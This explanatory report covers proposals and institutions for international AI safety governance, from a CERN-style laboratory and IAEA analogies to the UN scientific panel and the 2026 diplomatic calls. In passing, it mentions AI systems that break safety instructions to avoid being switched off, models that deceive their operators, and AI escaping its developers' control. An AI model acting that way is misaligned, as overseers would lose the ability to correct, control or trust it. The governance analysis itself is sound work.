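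### Where the staff would come from

Even without secrets, the laboratory would need researchers who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies that build them. Hiring these researchers could leave the companies with fewer people to notice a problem during training or argue against a release.

Suppose a laboratory hires 300 researchers, and a safety researcher accomplishes 50% more at an AI developer because the models and engineers are there. If 200 of the recruits come from developers, the world loses as much safety research as the laboratory produces. If only 100 do, and the other 200 are new to the field, the world gains the work of 150 laboratory researchers. The laboratory should therefore recruit heavily from mathematics, physics and other parts of computer science.

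The comparison undervalues a public laboratory's ability to give a useful method to every developer, since a developer may keep such a method to itself. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, so that researchers can work for both the laboratory and a developer. These would keep researchers in contact with frontier models, but a researcher who also works for OpenAI should not decide whether OpenAI's newest model is safe.

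### ITER and the cost of dividing the work

CERN collects money and decides how to spend it, while ITER's members mostly supply parts. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in 2006. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. Roughly 90% of these contributions are components, which each member orders through its own agency, usually from its own companies.

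The arrangement helped win political support, because every member's industry received contracts and learned to make fusion equipment. It also made the project harder to manage. ITER's director-general is responsible for the finished machine but does not control the national agencies that buy most of its parts. The members' council decides the most important questions unanimously and uses weighted votes for others when it cannot reach consensus.

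South Korea and Europe, for example, divided the work of building the nine sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel. The edges of the first sections were not accurate enough to weld as planned, and in early 2022 the French nuclear safety authority withheld permission to start joining them. Inspectors also found cracks in the pipes of the vessel's heat shield. The repairs contributed to another delay.

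| Year of the plan | Planned start of operation | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

After 18 years, the planned start was as far away as it had been at the beginning, although the 2024 plan aims to start with a more complete machine than earlier plans did. The estimated construction cost rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, but nobody can give an exact total because each member accounts separately for the parts it supplies.

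The division of work was only partly responsible for ITER's delays. The machine is the first of its kind, the pandemic interrupted deliveries, and a single national project might also have been late. But shared construction is risky. If the machine needs parts from all seven members, and each independently has a 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven do is only 48%.

The same danger applies to a frontier model that several countries build together, if one supplies the data, another the chips and a third the software. It applies much less to separate research projects, because when one of seven safety teams is late, the other six can still publish. A safety laboratory could have several sites without repeating ITER's problems, as long as no site had to wait for the others.

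CERN has avoided the worst of this because members pay mainly in cash, with no guarantee of getting it back in contracts. It spent CHF 633 million on procurement in 2025, and its procurement aims still include "better-balanced industrial return", so the political pressure to spread contracts remains. An AI laboratory would face that pressure from the start, when members chose the site and the chip supplier. The founding agreement should let the director buy from anyone and open offices only where the research needs them.

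### A climate panel instead of a laboratory

Frazier thinks an international body should study AI risks but doubts that a CERN for AI would work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbours who wanted to cooperate after the Second World War and agreed on what the laboratory was for. Today's governments compete in AI, restrict one another's access to chips and disagree about which risks matter. They would probably keep their best data and experts at home.

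He finds the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) easier to copy. The panel has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Scientists assess published studies, revise their drafts after comments from experts and governments, and produce reports that the members accept by consensus. Reviewers sent in more than 142,000 comments on its fifth assessment. The process gives even countries with few climate scientists a reason to trust the result.

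The panel's weaknesses would be serious in an AI version. It publishes a full assessment only every six or seven years, relies on unpaid experts, and receives voluntary contributions from about 25 countries. When the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, the panel lost about $2 million, nearly half its annual operating budget. Frazier therefore wants the AI version to have reliable funding, paid experts and more frequent reports.

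A panel would be cheaper and easier to start than a laboratory, and poorer countries would have more say in it. But it can only summarise published research. If companies keep their most worrying results secret, or nobody has studied a risk, the panel has little to assess. The two institutions therefore complement each other more than they compete, and governments could start with the panel.

### Whether more research is what the world lacks

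Some safety advocates regard every version of a CERN for AI as a distraction. They argue that the main obstacle to safety is the lack of enforceable rules, not a shortage of research. A laboratory can't stop developers from ignoring its findings when acting on them would delay a profitable model. A public laboratory that built its own models might also worsen the race between developers by adding a competitor. These advocates think governments should first agree on limits that no developer may cross, then appoint inspectors to check compliance.

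The best reply is that inspectors need tests. A law can forbid models that deceive their operators, but nobody can enforce it without a test that detects deception. Frazier describes how this works for cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit funded by insurers, uses accident reports to design crash tests. A core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists runs the tests and publishes the results, and regulators use them to improve safety standards. New accident reports then help the institute decide what to test next.

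This reply supports doing research alongside regulation, but not Frazier's stronger view that regulation should wait for research. Americans drove dangerous cars for decades before crash tests existed, and governments did not need a perfect test to require seat belts. Some AI rules also need little new science. A government can limit the compute a company uses to train a model without knowing how to align it, although checking compliance in other countries would be harder.

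Research matters most for deciding when a limit can safely end. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute fear that current safety techniques are inadequate for much more capable systems. If they are right, a rule against unsafe models would in effect ban those systems until someone found better techniques, and companies would press governments to lift the ban before then.

If a catastrophe is likely within two years, a laboratory that first needs five years of diplomacy will not prevent it, and officials should spend that time negotiating limits. If the dangerous period is longer, they have reason to start on both the limits and the laboratory, because the research will take time even after the laboratory opens. Either way, the rules should refer to the laboratory's tests and allow updates without a new treaty. A developer whose model failed a test would then have to fix it, even if the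 developer disagreed with the scientists.

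## International bodies that already exist for AI safety

Governments have created three international bodies for AI safety, but no shared research laboratory. A network of national institutes compares methods of testing AI models. Scientists summarise existing research for the other two, the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel. None of the three has a research budget or can tell anyone what to study.

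| | Network of institutes | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten members | More than 100 experts | 40 experts |
| Who chooses the experts | Each member staffs its own institute | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | The UN General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who pays | Each member, for its own work | Britain commissions it and houses the secretariat | The UN's existing budget, plus gifts |
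| Can governments change the text? | Yes, because most institutes are government offices | They can comment and dissent | The rules include no step for their approval |
| Time needed | 20 months from founding to the first guide | About a year for each full report | Three months for a preliminary report, then one report a year |

### Ten members that compare their tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Germany joined the original agreement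 in Seoul but was not one of the ten members in July 2026, weeks before it formally announced its own institute.

The members' funding varies widely. Britain's institute was already the best funded in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, while Canada's had C$50 million over five years. The EU's member, the AI Office, also enforces the AI Act, so its staff might one day use a shared testing method to build a case against a company.

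American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, evaluating Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on standard sets of questions. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how they met weekly and recorded details such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers. Anyone can download this model, so they did not need special access from a developer.

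These details matter because two careful teams can get very different results from the same model. Suppose an AI agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a computer each time it tries. A team that allows one attempt will report a 30% success rate, while a team that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 97%. A minister who saw only the two percentages might think the teams had tested different models.

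The second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-security (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led both exercises. The United States does not appear among the participants in either, although it remains a member of the network.

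The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how independent testers should choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. Individual members also published advice. The Canadian institute, for example, recommended that testers explain their aims and methods openly but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons.

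### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio became its chair. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note that the British government set the review's procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control.

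Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists France's national coordinator for AI and the head of Israel's plan for AI infrastructure among the nominees for the first report. Officials with an interest in promoting AI could therefore object to the text but not rewrite it. Ireland's adviser recorded a concern in the interim report of May 2024 that its tone was "excessively negative".

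The first full report followed in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argue in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too fast for a single annual report, so Bengio and his colleagues published shorter updates that October and November. The second full report, in February 2026, had 220 pages and 1,451 references. Its advisers came from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

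The International AI Safety Report (2026) states that its secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain does not appear to have published the secretariat's cost separately. The arrangement let work start quickly, but a British minister could end the support without asking the other countries.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research but may not recommend policies or cover military AI.

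Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recommended 40 of them for the panel. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

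The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has 58 pages and 386 references. The panel's members first met in March and published the report in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In it, they say they had full discretion over the content and reached broad agreement, though not on every point. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

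Even without government editing, others might influence the UN Scientific Panel on AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, but the panel has not published them. Its secretariat also belongs to a UN office with its own policy aims.

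Tucker and colleagues do not allege that anyone has captured the panel. The UN has taken one precaution by making the staff who edit the report answer to the panel on its content. Publishing members' interests would be an easy further step, as the European Medicines Agency already does for its experts.

### The case for two assessments

In August 2024, while states were still negotiating over a UN panel, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could produce an assessment that was quick, technically deep and acceptable to governments everywhere.

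Scientists can work fast and discuss uncertain forecasts if they control a report's text, but governments may ignore conclusions they had no part in writing. Governments are more likely to act on a report they have approved, but the approval process takes longer and may weaken the text. For example, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and each full assessment takes years.

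Choosing which subjects a report covers creates a similar problem. Many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it. A report that covers both concerns will interest more governments but leave less room for the technical questions about frontier models.

Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two assessments. The UN would run a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists, supported by a permanent organisation, would write the other at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. The two groups could share experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues warned against a UN panel run only by scientists, because it might weaken the coverage of risk without gaining much legitimacy.

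The UN chose roughly that design. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

The early results only partly support the warning. The UN panel's report does cover severe risks, including AI systems that break safety instructions to avoid being switched off, and Tucker and colleagues complain that it gives catastrophic risk too much prominence compared with existing harms. The report also came out much sooner than it would have if governments had needed to approve it.

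That speed is valuable. The panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows between three and eight times in the year between reports. Over the climate panel's six-year cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold, so an assessment on that timetable would describe systems no longer in use.

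The case for a separate technical report has proved stronger. The UN panel's report covers seven areas in 58 pages, including farming, culture and children's rights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is almost four times as long and focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, giving officials the detail they need to decide whether a safeguard works.

Legitimacy is harder to judge, because no government has yet had to accept a conclusion against its interests from either group. Governments approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, which gives the panel a broader mandate than a report that Britain commissioned. But they did not vote on the panel's findings, and the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, voted against the members. Requiring governments to approve the text line by line might have committed them more firmly to the findings, but it might also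 have allowed the United States to block the text.

The two assessments share experts. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's adviser on the first safety report, sits on the UN panel. This overlap makes coordination easier, as Pouget and colleagues hoped, but it also makes agreement between the reports less reassuring than if two independent groups had reached the same conclusion.

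The safety report had no permanent international host by February 2026. Pouget and colleagues had considered three candidates: the network of institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations. They rated the network "strong" at withstanding political disputes because it had few members and concentrated on technical work. That rating now looks too generous, because in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute.

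### How the United States and China treat these bodies

The United States has become less willing to support assessments that it does not control. It backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the second. After the United States voted against the UN panel, its representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" when the UN launched its annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

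The first full session of that dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states invited and the new panel's report to consider. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The United States was more active in groups it led. In late June, 34 other countries had joined it in a statement on AI opportunities at a summit about supply chains for chips and minerals.

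China supported the second safety report and voted for the UN panel, but it is not in the network of institutes. It has presented itself as an ally of developing countries. This is shrewd diplomacy, because governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first in the consultations before Geneva, while most other groups ranked safety first.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, a year after China's premier proposed it. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), but the members had not decided who would lead it or how to govern it.

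The organisation is outside the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. Its founding agreement promises beneficial, safe and fair AI, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The clearest offer so far came from China's President Xi Jinping, who pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The training might help countries use AI, but it is not a programme of safety research.

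Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts called the World AI Cooperation Organization more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said that few African countries had joined. The point about African membership seems too dismissive, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders, about a third of the total. The experts' doubts about its commitments are more persuasive. The organisation would become relevant to safety research if its members gave it a budget and let its scientists publish findings that embarrassed Chinese companies.

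### Coordination without a common budget

Shared methods let one country use another's results. If Singapore has tested a model in a way that Kenya trusts, Kenya's few specialists can study something else, such as how the model behaves in Swahili. The scientific reports also save effort, because a small ministry can't read 1,451 studies itself. They also give officials from rival countries a common description of the risks to debate.

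Coordination between countries does not give any of them access to a model. Britain and the United States belonged to the same network in September 2026, but no network rule could stop one member from asking companies to deny the other access to their models. Some people want binding oversight partly for this reason.

The three bodies also cannot fill the gaps they find. When the UN panel concludes that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, it cannot commission experiments and can only hope that a national funder, a charity or a company will pay for them.

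The members of the network could create a small common fund, but their budgets differ so much that Britain would supply most of the money. If Britain, the United States and Canada each contributed 5% of their institutes' annual funding, Britain would pay £3.3 million, the United States $500,000 and Canada C$500,000. The total, about $5.3 million, would cover roughly nine grants of the Alignment Project's average size, and more than four-fifths of it would come from Britain. The other members might reasonably see the fund as British even if an international committee ran it.

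A cheaper improvement would be for the two scientific groups to publish a ranked list of unanswered questions with each report. National funders could then announce which questions they were funding, so others could choose different ones. Nobody could force the funders to cover the whole list, but they would at least know which questions had no funding.

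## Proposals for a single international authority over advanced AI

In 1946 the United States offered to put all dangerous atomic research under one international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments created in 1957, had far less power. Both designs have influenced proposals for AI. The existing scientific panels and network of institutes for AI can advise governments but can't bind them.

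### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented the plan to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. An Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect less dangerous work. It would also do its own research, so that its staff knew at least as much about atomic weapons as anyone trying to build them secretly.

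The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers to the State Department had worked out the reasoning that spring. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors of a national plant would have to guess what its government intended. If only the authority could run such plants, inspectors would just have to find any run by someone else.

Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and give up its existing ones, but only once the controls were working.

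Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first, then discuss controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, and Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its own before anyone could check for such a program.

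The Soviet government also had little reason to give up its veto when most UN members sided with the United States. At the end of December, the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union could still block it there. Stalin had ordered an urgent weapons programme before Baruch presented the plan, so a fairer plan might also have failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

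### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, in December 1953. Governments agreed on its statute in October 1956, and it began in July 1957. Its tasks were to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to check that countries did not use its help for military purposes.

The agency does not own the world's reactors or have exclusive rights to any research. At first it could inspect only the materials and plants it had helped supply or that countries chose to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but it exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers.

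A treaty created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no owners. All members meet once a year, but a board of 35 countries makes most decisions. If the board finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council, where permanent members can veto action. Members must pay contributions based on the UN's scale, and the United States pays about a quarter. The regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to inspections. Voluntary contributions fund most of the help to poorer countries.

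After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been checking declared sites for years. They needed weapons experts on loan from the nuclear powers to understand what they had found. The agency's members then agreed on stronger inspections, which each country can choose whether to accept. An AI inspectorate could miss secret projects in the same way if it visited only the data centres that governments declared.

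### Three designs for AI

In 2023, campaigners proposed the closest equivalent to Baruch's authority, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would run the world's only facility for building the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Member countries would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Most AI companies could carry on as before. MAGIC would release its discoveries only after showing they were safe, and its members would share the benefits.

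MAGIC would remove the pressure to beat competitors. It would also simplify inspection for the reason Oppenheimer gave, since any very large training run outside the facility would break the rules, whatever its purpose. But there would be no other laboratory to notice a mistake, which is the danger Bengio's network is meant to avoid. A safety researcher whose idea MAGIC rejected would also have nowhere else to test it on a frontier model.

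MAGIC's members would have to keep lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same ability to a sixth each year. After two years, developers could build a banned system with a thirty-sixth of the original compute, well below the limit. Each time members lowered the limit, the ban would cover more companies and universities.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield proposes separate bodies for inspection and development. An International AI Agency would check that countries regulate frontier developers properly, and would eventually audit data centres. A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would train the frontier models and gradually absorb other projects. Under a third arrangement, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified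 could import the most advanced chips.

This gives countries a strong practical reason to join. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore withhold chips fairly effectively.

Inspectors could also learn something about how a data centre uses its chips without reading its customers' data. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If a secret run uses 10% of a data centre's chips and none of those chips can respond, an auditor who tests 50 chips has a 99.5% chance of hitting at least one of them. This works only for chips that the auditor knows about, so the agency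 would need a reliable register of chips.

An inspector with no model of its own can judge other people's models more impartially than MAGIC could judge itself. But the United States might not let a foreign agency halt the project it leads. The nuclear powers exempted themselves from full inspection, and a similar exemption for AI would leave out the models that matter most. Belfield expects the whole system to take years or decades, and acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if progress depended less on compute.

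In April 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI governance researcher Anka Reuel called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". Governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academics would guide it as it looked for technical and political solutions. Marcus argues that some problems are too complex for one laboratory and offer companies too little financial incentive to work on them.

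Calling the agency "non-profit" adds little, because an agency made up of states has no shareholders. Its neutrality would depend on whether the companies guiding it could vote, choose the director or withdraw their funding. An agency that mainly sought agreement would be easier to start than MAGIC, but it would have no obvious way to deal with a developer that ignored it.

### Starting before governments agree

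In September 2024, Harris and Deb, in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, proposed using charitable money to start an international institution without waiting for a treaty. Foundations would hire technical, legal and policy experts immediately. The institution would help governments make their rules compatible, develop good practice and publish what it learned. If it worked, its founders might eventually donate it to the United Nations.

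Harris and Deb's main precedent is Ted Turner, the American media owner, who promised the UN $1 billion in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than that in dues. Turner set up a foundation to channel the gift, and UN officials kept control over how the money was used. Harris and Deb also cite the World Health Organization, to which the Gates Foundation gave $531 million in 2018–2019, roughly 9% of the budget. The United States gave $893 million, about 15%.

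These donors supported organisations that member states already governed. The interim institution would start without members, and its founders would choose the staff and the first priorities. Harris and Deb accept that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and want checks on the funders' power. Deb was a managing director at the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, which gives him relevant experience and perhaps a favourable view of what philanthropists can do.

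A fixed closing date for the institution would help, because its director may be reluctant to hand over staff and a comfortable budget. The institution should also avoid repeating work that the UN panel and the network of institutes have begun since 2024. It could instead draft treaty clauses and try out inspections in data centres whose owners volunteer, leaving weapons-related tests to governments.

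| Design | Who would build the most advanced models | Who would check compliance | Consequence for a country that refused to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | MAGIC alone | Member countries, through a compute limit | Not settled |
| Belfield | An American-led partnership, in the end | A separate agency | No advanced chips |
| Marcus and Reuel | No change proposed | Not settled | Not settled |
| Harris and Deb | No change proposed | Nobody, at first | None |

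### The general argument over centralisation

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to ask when one global institution works better than several. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and don't defend any particular design.

One argument for a single international body is that it could have more authority. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that environmental negotiators avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and states did not agree to phase these down until 2016. In AI, one body might urge developers to publish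 their safety methods while another tells them to keep the same methods secret.

A single institution can also save money. It needs one secretariat and one team of scarce machine-learning experts, and a poor country can send one delegation instead of five. Coordination may improve, though Cihon and colleagues point out that separate bodies sometimes coordinate well on their own. For example, many trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades.

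One argument against a single authority is that negotiating it could be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially hard because a few states and companies have much more at stake, and know much more, than everyone else. A smaller group could agree faster and on stricter rules, but those rules would cover fewer countries.

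With a single authority, companies need to lobby only one body, and a fixed mission may keep it from adapting when the technology changes. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because a weak institution can block a better one and its failure can discredit the idea. Several bodies are less likely to fail together, but they can still be captured, because rich countries and companies can afford to attend every meeting and poor countries can't.

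The WTO also shows how one state can disable part of an international body. In December 2019 it lost the ability to hear appeals in trade disputes because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Cihon and colleagues had pointed out that the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank all had American support, and suggested that their authority might only reflect the power of the states behind them. If governments disagree about whether to restrain AI at all, creating a single institution will not resolve that disagreement.

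Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and expiry dates to prevent lock-in. An authority whose powers lapsed after five years would have to show that it still worked. But the renewal date would give a powerful member a chance to end the authority by blocking renewal. Members could reduce that risk by letting a two-thirds majority renew the powers, so that no single country could block it.

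Their advice for 2020 was to watch whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps. By late 2026, the national institutes had agreed on common testing advice, but the White House had asked companies to withhold models from the British institute, and no international body could inspect a developer. This makes a better case for adding an inspectorate than for merging everything into one institution. Research funding gains little from being housed with the inspectors, and a dispute over inspections could freeze it along with the rest of the budget.

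### Whether a joint project would stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject even an international project with exclusive rights to build superhuman AI. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they argue that nobody knows how to build it safely, so pooling the world's scientists would help no more than pooling alchemists would have helped to make gold.

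Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that such a project would stop when it should. They think its leaders would come to see their job as approving research. Those leaders might have to refuse thousands of proposals over decades, while enthusiastic scientists promised a cure for cancer. In 1986, Chernobyl's operators went ahead with their disastrous test after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three postponements in quick succession. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI project that had failed a safety test three times would likewise go ahead on the fourth attempt. They say they are less confident about institutions than about AI.

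The organisations in both examples operated the machine and decided whether it was safe to run. People have resisted similar pressure when they had no project of their own to protect. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide while the company that wanted to sell it pressed her to decide. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. An AI project could likewise need permission from outside inspectors, who would have to refuse unless they saw evidence of safety.

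Suppose a project's own director has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous step. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 89%. If three outside bodies must all agree, and each independently has the same 20% chance of error, the chance falls to 8%. Over 30 steps, however, it rises to 21%. The bodies would also not be fully independent if they relied on the same tests. Requiring outside approval would greatly reduce the risk, but not enough for a project that kept taking such steps for decades, if one mistake could kill everyone.

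A better answer is to let the laboratory's scientists study existing models but not train more powerful ones. There would then be no fourth test to approve. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an international project would need a ban on building such AI everywhere else. If governments can enforce that ban, they can apply it to the laboratory too. The scientists might still discover ways to make AI more capable and ask to use them, so the ban's administrators would have to keep refusing. But without a laboratory, they would face the same pressure from companies and governments, with less prospect of research that could one day make it safe to lift the ban.

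### The diplomatic calls of autumn 2026

Several governments began to discuss an international authority more seriously in September 2026. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texting other leaders for support. Mark Carney of Canada replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

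The result was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. It contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region gain access to scientific expertise.
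3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The third request resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency more than the Baruch Plan. It includes no exclusive laboratory or power to punish, and the leaders only asked others to explore it. They addressed the first request to companies but did not name the law that would make testing mandatory.

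Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, which makes the call more than a Western project. They would still need cooperation from countries whose companies build frontier models. Their best leverage is probably their combined market. If the European Union and the other signatories all required the same test before a model went on sale, most developers would find it expensive to stay out of that market.

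By contrast, a White House official said before a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September that the United States would press members not to create new institutions to govern AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended the meeting in person.

All G20 members accepted a final statement covering topics such as innovation, skills, intellectual property and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Ministers also agreed on the Carolina Principles, which recommend using each industry's existing rules where possible and adding new ones only for new issues. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,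 as saying that countries could apply the principles "within any legal system". This approach respects national sovereignty and leaves little for an international authority to do.

Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye are G20 members that also signed the September call. The call and the G20 ministers' statement are compatible only if AI that can escape its developers' control counts as a new issue. The statement also does not commit China to the American view. At the ministers' meeting, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, supported a global system of AI governance and a leading role for the UN in standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

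Britain hopes to find common ground when it leads the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Prime Minister Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, which may explain why he didn't sign the September call. The "Manchester Compact" that he called for in November would also cover incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). It would be an agreement on principles, without a new laboratory or research fund.

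Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A "coalition of the willing" could go ahead without everyone, but the G20 normally works by consensus and has no power to compel its members.

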